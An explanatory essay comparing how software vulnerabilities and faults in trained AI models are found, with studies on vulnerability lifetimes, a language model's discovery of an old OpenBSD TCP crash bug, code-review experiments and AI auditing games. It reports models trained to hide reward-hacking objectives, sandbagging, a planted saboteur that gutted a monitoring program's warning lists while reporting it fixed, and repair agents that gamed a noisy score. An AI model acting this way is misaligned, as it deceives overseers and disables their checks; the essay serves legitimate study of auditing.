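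The vulnerabilities that developers fix are also getting older, by about 43 days a year. Alexopoulos and colleagues doubt a prominent Linux developer's explanation for reports of very old faults, that the project now fixed security problems faster than it created them. If developers introduced fewer new faults, young ones should become rarer among each year's fixes and the distribution of ages should change shape, but it has stayed exponential while its mean has grown. The researchers do see a sign that the oldest code may be maturing, because vulnerable code is younger on average than the rest, and in some projects, including Chromium, the difference is widening. They acknowledge the objection that nobody is looking for faults in the oldest code.

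They also looked for an effect of fuzzing, which became common in open-source projects around 2016. Fuzzers are well suited to finding memory faults, so the lifetimes of those faults should have risen briefly as the tools found old ones and then fallen as they caught new ones early. In Linux, memory faults followed the same trend as the others. One reason may be that code can still contain many faults after it has been fuzzed. A researcher reported a batch of faults in the Linux code for USB devices in 2017 and another in 2019, and a different fuzzer then found more. Fuzzing may also have had benefits that are missing from these data, because most of the 3,000 or more Linux bugs that one fuzzer had found never received an entry in the vulnerability database.

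### Other methods, shorter lifetimes

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (Li and Paxson, 2017) covered 3,094 vulnerabilities in 682 projects. For each vulnerability, Li and Paxson looked up when the lines that the fix deleted or modified had last been changed, and used the most recent of those dates as the date the vulnerability was introduced. This gives a deliberate lower bound on its age, since a later edit to the same lines makes an old fault look new. Even so, a third of the vulnerabilities were more than three years old when developers fixed them. In half of the projects the median lifetime exceeded 438 days, and the oldest fault, in the Kerberos login system, had lasted more than 21 years.

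Alexopoulos and colleagues later checked this method against their hand-traced cases and found that its estimates were 347 days too low on average. The two teams also disagree about whether some types of fault stay undetected longer. Li and Paxson found a median lifetime of 230 days for SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a web form, and 781 days for buffer overflows. Alexopoulos and colleagues also found differences between types across their whole sample, but none were statistically significant within Linux, Chromium or Firefox. They attribute the overall differences to some projects having more faults of certain types and also fixing all faults more slowly. Li and Paxson found almost no correlation between a fault's severity and its lifetime, which suggests that severe faults aren't found any sooner.

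*The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* (Iannone, Guadagni and colleagues, 2023) studied 3,663 vulnerabilities in 1,096 projects, again working back from each fix to the commits behind the vulnerability. Half remained unfixed for more than a year. On average, it took at least four commits to introduce a vulnerability. Developers with heavy workloads made most of these commits, often during maintenance, and the usual fix was to add input checks. Heartbleed, with its single missing check in a newly written feature, was therefore unusually easy to explain. A vulnerability created by four commits still has a cause in the source code, but no single person made the mistake.

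Li and Paxson looked up the lines that each fix deleted or modified, so they had to leave out the 22.8 per cent of fixing commits that only added code. These include the common fix of only adding a check.

### Which faults the counts leave out

All three studies count only faults that were eventually found and publicly fixed. A vulnerability that entered Linux in 2005 and is still there isn't in any of them, so the true average lifetime is probably longer than these figures. Alexopoulos and colleagues also excluded from their hand-traced cases any Linux faults that predate the project's current history, which begins in 2005, because nobody could say how old they were.

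The studies also omit faults that are caught early, which makes code look worse. Reviewers catch some of these before the code enters the project, and developers fix others before a release without listing them as vulnerabilities. The studies measure how long faults survive after escaping these checks. They can't show what share escapes, which one would need to know before calling review a failure.

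Some of the delay comes after a fault has been found. In *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026), Sridharkumar, Al Hajj Ibrahim and colleagues found 3,228 vulnerabilities that had left a public trace, such as a bug report or a fix, at least a year before they appeared in the national database. These were about 15 per cent of the 20,951 whose first trace came before their database entry. In a sample of 94 that they studied closely, the median time to patch was 9 days, but the median time to public disclosure was 619. In 65 of the 94, developers had fixed the fault and the database entry followed much later. In others, the maintainers underrated the problem or had abandoned the project. One maintainer wrote, "I'm not clever enough to resolve this", and asked for help.

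The same researchers ran automated detectors on 2,402 of these cases, and together the detectors caught 1,059, or 44 per cent. (The paper's abstract mentions four detectors, but the paper names and tests five.) This figure does not show that tools miss most faults in code, because only 1,213 of the cases came with material that at least one detector could process, and the detectors missed 154 of those. The most successful detector, which caught 525, analyses bug reports rather than code.

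The detectors that do read code have a worse problem, which is that they flag nearly all harmless cases. LineVul caught 219 of the 486 vulnerable cases it could process but also flagged 473 of 476 harmless ones. DeepDFA caught 323 of 393 and flagged 151 of 157 harmless ones. A detector that flags nearly everything will catch most faults, but it doesn't help a developer decide where to look. Similarly, in the Heartbleed case, the static tools either missed the fault or needed somebody to point them at it.

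### A language model reads the old code

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that it judged too dangerous for general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers used the model to search old code. They put a program and its source code on an isolated computer and asked the model to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a vulnerability might be, ran the program to test its guess, and repeated this until it had a report or gave up. The researchers first had the model rate every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs, then ran many copies, each concentrating on a different file. Another copy checked the finished reports and removed trivial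 ones.

Its oldest find was a 27-year-old fault in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The fault let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that responded over the network.

The bug was in the code for TCP, the protocol that most internet connections use. TCP numbers every byte sent, so that the receiver can report which bytes have arrived. In 1998, OpenBSD added an improvement that lets the receiver report ranges that arrived after a gap, so that the sender can resend only what is missing. The sender keeps a list of the gaps, which the code calls holes. If it has sent bytes 1 to 20 and the receiver has acknowledged 1 to 10 and 15 to 20, the list contains one hole, covering bytes 11 to 14. When a new report arrives, the sender goes through the list and shrinks or deletes any hole that the reported range overlaps. If the range reveals a new gap, the sender adds a hole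 to the end of the list.

Three weaknesses combined to cause the crash:

1. The code checked that the end of the reported range was plausible but did not check the start. This was normally harmless, since a range that starts too early covers the same real bytes.
2. If one report deleted the only hole and also revealed a new gap, the code tried to attach the new hole to a list that no longer had any entries. It wrote to an invalid address, and the machine crashed.
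3. The code's test of whether one byte number comes before another can give the wrong answer when the two numbers are very far apart.

The second weakness looks impossible to trigger because a report's range would have to start in two places at once. A report deletes the hole only if its range starts at or before the start of the hole, and it reveals a new gap only if its range starts after the highest byte the receiver has acknowledged so far, which lies beyond the hole. But TCP's byte numbers have 32 binary digits and return to zero after 4,294,967,295, so OpenBSD could not compare them directly. It subtracted one from the other and checked whether the result, stored as a signed number, was negative. A signed 32-bit number can't exceed 2,147,483,647, so a larger result becomes negative.

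Suppose the hole starts at byte 1,000, the highest acknowledged byte is 1,500, and the attacker reports a range that starts at 2,147,484,748. To check whether the range starts before the hole, the code subtracts 1,000 from the attacker's number and gets 2,147,483,748. That is 101 more than the maximum, so the computer stores −2,147,483,548, and the code treats the negative result as a yes. To check whether the range starts after the highest acknowledged byte, the code subtracts the attacker's number from 1,500 and gets −2,147,483,248, which it also treats as a yes. A clock face has the same ambiguity, since six o'clock is both six hours before twelve and six hours after it. With both conditions met, the code deletes the hole, tries to add another and crashes the machine.

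The researchers ran the model about a thousand times on OpenBSD for less than $20,000, and the runs also produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this bug cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

Another find was in FFmpeg, the video library in the table above. A video frame consists of pieces called slices, and FFmpeg keeps a table showing which slice owns each part of the frame. In that table, 65,535 meant "no slice". But FFmpeg did not limit the number of slices, so an attacker could build a frame with enough of them that a real slice received the number 65,535. FFmpeg would then mistake a nonexistent part of the frame for a real neighbour and write outside its own memory. This use of 65,535 dated from 2003 but became a vulnerability only in 2010, when developers reorganised the code. According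 to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the page that launched the search programme, automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching it. The researchers rated the vulnerability below critical and thought an attacker would struggle to exploit it.

### How many of the reports are real

Anthropic gave about 50 partner organisations access to the model and searched more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. In its progress report of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), it counted 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in those projects, of which the model rated 6,202 high or critical. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, had checked 1,752 of these serious ones. They confirmed that 1,587 (90.6 per cent) were real, but only 1,094 (62.4 per cent) deserved a high or critical rating. Carlini and colleagues had earlier reported that human experts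 gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89 per cent of 198 cases. The 62.4 per cent figure is probably the better guide because it comes from a larger sample.

Much of this success depended on a good test oracle. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory faults partly because a standard tool reliably confirms them, and they had not come across a false positive in FFmpeg. No such tool exists for faults in a program's logic.

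Developers have fixed far fewer faults than Mythos has found. In April, fewer than 1 per cent of its findings had been fully patched. By late May, Anthropic had disclosed an estimated 530 serious vulnerabilities to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Anthropic said that the usual 90-day disclosure window was still open, that maintainers had too little time, and that some had asked it to slow down. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier found the low number of patches odd and objected that Anthropic withheld the details others would need to check its claims. He also disputed that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

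The 90-day explanation no longer works. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, a security company that has followed the project critically, took its figures from Anthropic's public ledger of 2 November. The ledger listed 37,966 findings, more than 1,600 duplicates, 419 withdrawn reports and only 217 fixes, 15 more than two months earlier. VulnCheck also found 442 published vulnerabilities that it could attribute to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger, so the ledger probably undercounts fixes.

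Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing* (in German), argues that part of VulnCheck's criticism misreads Anthropic's numbers, and that the ledger omits vulnerabilities that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. Mozilla, for instance, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox while testing the model.

The figures for curl, a widely used data-transfer program, are more worrying. VulnCheck counted 34 reports from a newer Anthropic service that leaves much of the checking to maintainers. curl's maintainers rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low in severity and had yet to assess nine. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) puts the total number of reports to curl at 45. Anthropic's claimed accuracy of 94.2 per cent comes from findings that people had checked,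 so it doesn't contradict the curl figures, but it is a poor guide to the reports maintainers will receive from the newer service. curl may also be an unusually hard target.

### Did the code hide the faults, or had nobody read it well enough?

A sceptic can take these results as evidence that the gap is overstated. Security-conscious programmers worked on OpenBSD for 27 years, and their code still contained a bug that allowed a remote crash. One search of about a thousand projects produced more than 20,000 candidate faults, and a large number would remain even if many turn out to be false or trivial. If some of the world's most closely examined software contained this many faults, being able to read the code helped less than most people assumed.

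The same bug can also support the view that the gap is real. Everything needed to understand the bug was in the source code. Once the model had found it, Carlini and colleagues could explain it in a few paragraphs, and anyone who can do the subtraction can check the explanation. On this view, the fault survived because no earlier reader had been patient and skilled enough to combine three separate weaknesses, and the model found it without any change to the code.

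The defender's argument seems stronger, with some qualifications. The model ran the programs as well as reading them, and for memory faults it had a nearly perfect way to check its guesses. It is also a trained model, so nobody can fully explain why it looked where it did. This matters less because a maintainer can judge the finished report without trusting whoever wrote it.

The sceptic is still right that finding dozens of faults in OpenBSD does not show how many remain. If independent searchers kept reporting the same faults, they would probably be running out of new ones. Under 5 per cent of Anthropic's findings are duplicates, but that figure is hard to interpret because many findings have not been properly checked and nobody knows how independent the searches were. People have become better at finding faults by reading code better, but they still cannot put an upper limit on how many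 are left.

### What code reviewers actually do

The sceptics' other claim about code, that nobody reviews a large codebase in full, is literally true. Li and Paxson put the Linux kernel at 20 million lines. At 300 lines an hour, a single reader would need nearly 67,000 hours, or about 37 working years, and developers would have rewritten much of the kernel in the meantime. Large projects and companies instead review each change before it goes in. Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, in *Modern Code Review* (2018), studied nine million reviewed changes at Google, where nearly every change needs a colleague's approval. The median change was 24 lines long, and most had just one reviewer. In such a company, someone other than the author may have looked at almost every line, even though nobody has reviewed the whole codebase at once.

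This kind of review catches fewer defects than its reputation suggests. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) found that developers and managers at Microsoft named finding defects as the main reason for reviews. But only about one in seven of the 570 review comments it classified concerned a defect, and those were mostly small slips in logic. More comments suggested ways to make the code cleaner. Reviews also spread knowledge of the code through the team, which helps with tracing and repairing faults later. Reading one change at a time can miss bugs like the one in OpenBSD. Its three weaknesses did harm only in combination, so a reviewer could reasonably have let any one of them pass.

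Fixes need review as well. Li and Paxson found that about 7 per cent of security fixes did not fully fix the vulnerability, and nearly 5 per cent harmed the software in some other way. Repairs to source code are therefore more likely to need further work than the Heartbleed patch suggests, though they are still far more precise than retraining a model.

Programmers now also use language models to write code, which makes change-by-change review harder. Such review depends on changes being small and on at least one person, the author, having understood each of them. A model can produce thousands of lines in the time a reviewer needs for a few dozen, and if a team accepts them without reading them, no human has ever understood that code. In its May report, Anthropic wrote that customers of its code-scanning tool had used another of its models to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three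 weeks. If those patches failed as often as the ones Li and Paxson studied, about 150 would have left the vulnerability partly unfixed, and someone would have to read the patches to find out which. Large rewrites can also create new vulnerabilities. FFmpeg developers turned a harmless oddity into a vulnerability merely by reorganising the code, and a model that translates a whole program into another language makes changes of that sort throughout the program.

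Code that nobody has read can still be read later. AI-written code adds to the code that people could read but nobody has, but it doesn't make source code like a model's weights. It does weaken any argument that relies on what human reviewers actually did.

### Bugs in the software that makes models

The closest comparison between code and AI in this literature concerns the programs that build, train and run neural networks. *Towards Understanding the Challenges of Bug Localization in Deep Learning Systems* (Jahan, Shah and Rahman, 2024) tested four existing techniques for finding the part of a program responsible for a reported bug. The test covered 2,365 bugs from deep-learning systems and 2,913 from conventional software, and all four did significantly worse on the deep-learning bugs.

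The techniques worked better on errors in the shape or type of the arrays of numbers that flow through a network, because these errors tend to show in the code's structure. They did poorly on bugs involving graphics processors, which often depend on hardware and drivers outside the project. The researchers found that many deep-learning bugs were extrinsic, meaning their causes lay in the training data or the hardware rather than the source code. A tool that can only point to a source file cannot correctly identify the cause of such a bug.

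This is evidence that tracing a bug becomes harder as its cause moves out of the code. It is only indirect evidence about trained models, because the bugs were reported by people who build and use deep-learning software, and a model that flatters its users would not normally count as a bug. The techniques also rely on matching a report to a file, so their own limits may partly explain the poor results.

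There seems to be no study of trained models like the work on vulnerability lifetimes. It would need a list of separate faults, with the dates when each appeared and disappeared. Public records of AI incidents are not such a list, because they record harms and embarrassments. Several incidents may share one cause, and many faults cause no incident. Developers could estimate when a fault appeared by testing the copies of a model they save during training for the same behaviour, much as OpenAI measured how often "goblin" appeared as training went on. The end date is harder to establish, because a behaviour that falls from one answer in a thousand to one in a million after retraining has no obvious end, whereas a programmer can usually name the commit that removed a faulty line.

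## Experiments that hide a fault and ask people to find it

Counts of known vulnerabilities can't show what share of faults a careful examiner would catch. Researchers can get round this by planting a fault and counting how many examiners find it. Software engineers have tested code reviewers this way for years, and AI researchers now run similar tests on trained models. The examiners and the scoring differ, but no other evidence comes as close to a direct comparison of code and models.

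### Reviewers who missed short, well-known flaws

Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, hired 30 developers to review a web application with known vulnerabilities. Later researchers cite the study as showing that manual review was relatively ineffective, and that it can be expensive because it takes several reviewers to find a vulnerability.

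Two later experiments show more clearly why reviewers miss faults. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 146 people recruited online, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience. Each reviewed a change of about 140 lines to a Java program that managed employees' holidays. In one version, the program pasted an employee's ID straight into a database query, which allows SQL injection. In the other, it let employees buy a negative number of extra holiday days. The program multiplied the number of days by a price, so anyone who "bought" minus five days would receive money. The researchers did not mention security until the participants had finished. They then said that the change contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let the participants look again.

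Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues ran a similar experiment in *Less is More* (2022), with 150 people and a 160-line change that let users register for a web service. The change had two flaws. When a database error occurred, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an old scrambling method that attackers can break quickly. Some participants received no special instructions, while others learned at the start that the researchers were interested in security.

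| Planted flaw | Found without a hint | Found with a hint |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (2021) | 52 of 80 (65%) | 65 of 80 (81%) |
| Negative number of days (2021) | 14 of 66 (21%) | 21 of 66 (32%) |
| Password written to a log (2022) | 1 of 33 (3%) | 19 of 41 (46%) |
| Outdated password protection (2022) | 7 of 33 (21%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |

In the 2021 experiment, the same people received the hint after their first attempt, so the right-hand column includes those who had already succeeded without it. In the 2022 experiment, the two columns cover different people.

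A single sentence about security made reviewers much more likely to notice the logged password. If reviewers work independently and each has the same chance of success, it would take about 98 unprompted reviewers to have a 95 per cent chance that at least one notices it, but only five prompted ones. The one person who spotted it unprompted worked at a bank that regularly warned its staff about sensitive information in logs. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) found the same inattention in a survey of developers. Only nine mentioned security when asked what they focus on during review, but when the researchers brought it up, 111 said that they always consider it.

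Inattention was only part of the problem, since about half the prompted reviewers still missed the logged password and two-thirds of the warned ones never noticed the negative number. Some reviewers in the 2022 experiment also had a security checklist. One version had only seven items, all relevant to the code, but it made no significant difference. Many who failed said they lacked the knowledge. An expert could do the task, because two security engineers who tried it beforehand found both flaws.

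Participants worked at their own pace, and those who spent longer were more likely to find the logged password. The researchers scored only whether each person found the planted flaws, so the results give little information about false alarms, though some occurred. The 2021 change also contained an ordinary bug, and eight of the people who missed the negative number said they had mistaken this bug for the vulnerability.

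### A model with a hidden objective

The corresponding experiment for models is called an auditing game. One group trains a model to have a problem, and another group, which does not know what the problem is, tries to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues, four teams examined a model whose objective was reward hacking, which means pursuing whatever the training process scores highly, even when it isn't what the developers wanted. The researchers had also trained the model to hide this objective. Three of the four teams uncovered the objective.

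Four teams are too few to establish a success rate, and a team that has learned the answer can't play again. In July 2025, Anthropic therefore gave the same game to AI agents, which can start afresh any number of times. Its investigator agent could chat with the model, search the training data and use interpretability tools. It found the hidden objective in 13 per cent of runs. Its main weakness was sticking to an early idea. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and had another process combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent.

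What the examiners could access mattered a great deal. Anthropic reports that interpretability tools and searching the training data were key to winning. In a separate 2025 game about sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on tests, examiners who could only talk to the models failed to identify the sandbaggers. Code reviewers usually need only the source code, but someone auditing a model may need the weights and the data that shaped them, which few companies publish.

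Anthropic developed its agents on the same game that it used to test them, so the 42 per cent may overstate their ability. Agents also lose track of long investigations in ways that people don't, so they are imperfect substitutes for human auditors.

### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

An experiment on one model with one hidden behaviour can't show how auditing works in general. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses 56 models made from Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model with about 70 billion weights. Each model has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring one country's interests in policy discussions, inventing citations about AI safety or giving only positive feedback to researchers from one company. Each behaviour appears in four models because the researchers planted it in two ways, with example conversations or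 with written descriptions of the behaviour, and then used two methods, one more effective than the other, to train the models not to admit it.

The extra training was necessary because many of the models readily admitted their behaviour when asked. Sceptics of the gap could make more of this advantage of trained models, since nobody can ask an ordinary program about its faults. But a model may have a habit it cannot describe, and its admissions may be false. One tool in this study adjusts a model's internal activity to make it more honest, and the adjusted models often admitted to problems they did not have.

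The examiner was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly cheap model. In each run, the agent wrote 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words) while investigating one model, then made ten guesses about that model's hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if another model judged at least one guess correct. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model with each set of tools, so every figure below summarises 896 runs.

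| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with prompts generated automatically | 58.0% |
| Messages that the model writes in the role of a user, with prompts generated automatically | 53.2% |
| Opening words that the model must continue, with prompts generated automatically | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three methods without the generated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
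| Summaries of 50 test conversations run by Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best three tools only needed to send the model text and read its output. The results of the five tools that look inside the model depended on how the researchers had trained it. These tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models trained with written descriptions and the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training against confessing, they made the agent slightly worse than it was with chat alone.

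Tools that look inside a model did help with particular behaviours. With chat alone, the agent noticed in one of 16 runs that a model was biased against the regulation of AI. A tool that breaks the model's internal activity into nameable features showed activity connected with government and regulation. That prompted the agent to ask about AI policy, and it noticed the bias in eight runs. But with two of the simpler tools, it did so in 15.

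Agents often had the evidence but misread it. One planted behaviour was to fake solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the expected answers. The internal tool showed features related to the inputs and outputs of programming contests, yet agents kept asking general questions about puzzles. Another model became more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents took it for sycophancy. Similarly, a reviewer can read the line that multiplies days by a price without thinking of a negative number.

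The training method made the largest difference. On the easiest group of models, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on average across the tools. On the hardest group, which had learned the behaviour from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, it succeeded in 22.2 per cent, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which group future models will resemble, so a good result on one kind of model may not carry over to another.

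### An audit that included innocent models

Auditors in these games know that something is wrong with the model, which makes it hard to measure false alarms. To address this, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, included two harmless models alongside three they had trained to sabotage work at Anthropic, but not to hide it. One researcher, who plays a similar part in Anthropic's audits of new models, had two hours to identify the saboteurs among the five. He started with about 2,100 test conversations that an automated auditor had held with the models.

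He classified all five correctly. He put the chance that each saboteur was trying to sabotage Anthropic above 97 per cent, and below 50 per cent for each harmless model. In one conversation, the auditor asked a saboteur to repair a monitoring program that kept crashing. The model emptied the lists of warning signs that the program searched for and reported that the program now worked. This was easy to recognise because the model had done its damage in source code, where anyone can compare the program before and after the change and see what was removed.

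The automated auditor did much worse alone. Its summary report and average scores clearly exposed only one saboteur. Its notes on individual conversations almost always flagged sabotage by the other two, but those notes got lost among thousands of others, many of which described milder bad behaviour. Even the harmless models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, so the averages could not separate the saboteurs from the harmless models. The researcher succeeded by reading the highest-scoring conversations himself.

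Five models are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, and models that don't try to hide anything are easier to audit. Still, the study's auditor could report a fault in a model that had none, which was not possible in the code-review experiments or AuditBench. The AuditBench agent could make nine wrong guesses in each successful run without penalty.

### Repairing ten failures that already had tests

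Finding a fault is only useful if someone can then do something about it. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an agent that reduced failures such as sycophancy and political bias with little human help. Chen, Wen and Kirchner then studied automated repair of ten failures, including sycophancy, deception, made-up claims and the leaking of private information, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which Anthropic published in August 2026.

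For each failure, they chose a small open model that had it and gave the task to five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent would read earlier research, propose a way to retrain the model, train it for about 30 minutes and receive a score. The agents shared their results and could continue for up to 48 hours. They could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on the test questions, and another AI system read their code to enforce this.

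The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and perfect performance a method closed. If a repair raised the share of good answers on a test from 60 to 90 per cent, it closed 30 of the missing 40 points, or three-quarters of the gap. Each failure had three to five tests, and Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together before taking a root. A method that closed 80 per cent of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 53 per cent. This discouraged repairs that worked on only one kind of question.

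Chen and colleagues then checked the best repairs on a test that the agents had never seen, and the top-scoring method beat the original model for all ten failures. Petri held longer conversations designed to provoke each failure, and the repaired models did better in almost every setting. The gains also held when the researchers applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. When they let agents improve the score on a single test, the gains did not carry over to other tests.

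Finally, they checked whether the repair had damaged the model's other abilities. They tested general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction-following with 200 or 300 questions each, which was only enough to detect drops of more than about 11 to 13 percentage points. Instruction-following fell in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The methods passed because these drops were within the margin of error, but a fall in every case suggests that the repairs damaged the model. Someone who adds a missing comparison to a program would not expect its other functions to get worse.

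Anthropic reports that the agents' repairs for deception closed 85 per cent of the gap, while those of human researchers closed 20 per cent. The agents did less well on sycophancy, where the full system closed between 23 and 30 per cent of the gap in runs designed to show which parts of the system mattered. The human figures come from 28 researchers who each had up to eight hours to propose a method and no chance to revise it after seeing results, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The agents' 85 per cent is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be partly luck.

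Some agents tried to exploit that luck. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted the same method to try for a better score. None of the repairs that Chen and colleagues report came from cheating. But resubmitting could work only because repairs were judged by a noisy score, whereas a programmer gains nothing by resubmitting a wrong patch to a reviewer who can read it.

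In another test, closer to commercial practice, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours repairing all ten failures together in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The repair used only about 2,400 training examples. The repaired version scored 65 per cent on a Petri audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full training.

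These results weaken the claim that developers can only nudge a model and hope it improves. With a good test for a failure, an automated process can reduce it substantially within two days, even in situations the process did not use. But it does not eliminate the failure, and Chen and colleagues did not check whether the gains would survive further training on other tasks. Repairs to code can fail too, and Li and Paxson found that 7 per cent of security patches are incomplete, but in those cases someone can point to what the patch missed.

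### Finding a line and describing a habit

The raw detection rates for code and models look surprisingly similar. Reviewers given a hint found 32 to 81 per cent of the flaws planted in code, depending on the flaw. Auditing agents found the planted behaviour in 22 to 58 per cent of runs, depending on the tool. The agents were examining a model with 70 billion weights and the reviewers about 150 lines of Java, so the sceptics can reasonably say that finding faults in models is easier than its reputation suggests.

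These two kinds of success differ, however, in how far the fault has been traced to its cause. A reviewer who reports the negative number of days has found the line and can see how the program misbehaves, and a programmer could repair it in a minute by adding a condition. An agent that correctly reports flattery wins the auditing game by describing a habit, without knowing which weights produce it or how often it will appear.

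The comparison also favours models because the code was so short. People who failed to find a flaw in 150 lines would have a far harder time with the tens of millions of lines in the Linux kernel, even if they knew that a flaw was there. But they could divide the kernel up and record which files they had read, so they would know how much was left. They could still miss faults like the one in OpenBSD, which come from several harmless-looking pieces. Auditors of a model can list the questions they have asked, but they have no list of those that remain.

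Time is harder to compare. The 2021 researchers excluded anyone who finished the whole experiment, including questionnaires, in under five minutes, while the auditor of the five Anthropic models took up to two hours after a machine had done the preliminary work. None of the studies gives both kinds of examiner a task of the same size. Cost may matter more in practice, because AI agents can repeat an audit hundreds of times, as Sheshadri and colleagues did. Repetition helps only if different runs notice different things, and an average success rate doesn't show whether they do.

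Outsiders are also at a greater disadvantage with models than with source code. The Java reviewers needed only the code on the screen. The AuditBench agents could not search the training data, yet their most successful tool worked especially well on models trained on written documents, probably because it prompts a model to produce similar text. When the agents had models write the user's messages, one model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed its secret. These tools seem to work partly by recovering traces of the training data, which a developer could look up directly.

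Neither kind of examiner can be sure of having found every fault. In the 2021 experiment, the researchers asked two senior developers to check that the code contained no problems beyond the planted ones. For about 140 lines, that check is fairly reliable. Sheshadri and colleagues could not get a similar check for their models, and they did not remove whatever odd habits Llama already had. An agent could therefore find a real problem and lose the game because it wasn't the planted one. Anthropic raised the same difficulty when it introduced its auditing agents, asking, "Did our audit catch everything?" Researchers can use planted behaviours to measure how often an audit catches faults of those kinds, but not to learn how many other faults there are.

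### Are planted faults like natural ones?

The planted flaws in code were probably easier to find than the faults that survive for years. Both experiments used well-documented types of mistake, each visible in a short piece of code without understanding a larger system. Heartbleed was also a familiar type of mistake, but recognising it required knowledge of a distant part of the library. However, the participants were reviewing unfamiliar code for a five-dollar donation to charity, and they might have tried harder with their own company's software.

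Planted model behaviours may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model narrowly on one behaviour tends to change a small and recognisable part of its internal activity, which may make the behaviour easier to find than one that emerges gradually from ordinary training. Training the model not to confess makes the behaviour harder to find, since nobody tries to hide an ordinary fault. The auditing agent was much weaker than the best models of 2026, and a stronger one would probably find more.

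Detecting flattery depends heavily on the setting. The AuditBench agent reliably detected it by chatting. OpenAI's testers also talked to the sycophantic GPT-4o but did not name the problem. The agent had been told there was something to find and had ten guesses, while the testers had to decide whether anything was wrong at all, as the Java reviewers did before anyone mentioned security.

Anthropic gives a more serious example in its 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its own models. Its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. The company could not identify a single root cause, although it found that the biased reasoning involved had become less common in its production models over time. It has since added tests for these behaviours, including a hacking exercise that cannot be solved within the permitted limits. Like the Heartbleed patch, these tests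 came after the fault had already done harm.

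## How learned behaviour is spread through the weights

A programmer can correct the holiday program by changing one line, because the people who wrote it divided it into named files and functions with separate jobs. Those who think the gap is real say that a trained network has no such divisions, so there is no single place to repair.

The smallest parts of a network are its units, usually called neurons. If each neuron stood for one thing that people could name, a large network would resemble a codebase with the labels missing, and researchers could put the labels back one by one. Some neurons do, such as those that respond to curves in an image classifier mentioned by Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) in *Toy Models of Superposition*. But they say such neurons seem rare in large language models, where a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

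### Five features in two neurons

Elhage and colleagues think that networks store more features than they have neurons. A feature is anything about the input that a network keeps track of, such as whether a text is in French. A network can give each feature a direction, meaning a particular mixture of neurons, instead of a neuron of its own. They call this superposition and trained tiny networks to show that it happens.

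One network had to compress five made-up features into two numbers and then reconstruct all five. When every feature was always present, it gave the two most important ones a dimension each and ignored the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

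The pentagon is small enough to work through by hand. The subjects in this table are invented, and each row gives the two neurons' values for a text about that subject alone.

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tax law | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Cricket | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| Grief | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| Python code | 0.31 | −0.95 |

Neuron 1 takes part in all five features and neuron 2 in four. A value of 0.31 on neuron 1 alone is therefore not enough to distinguish the tax law feature from the Python code feature.

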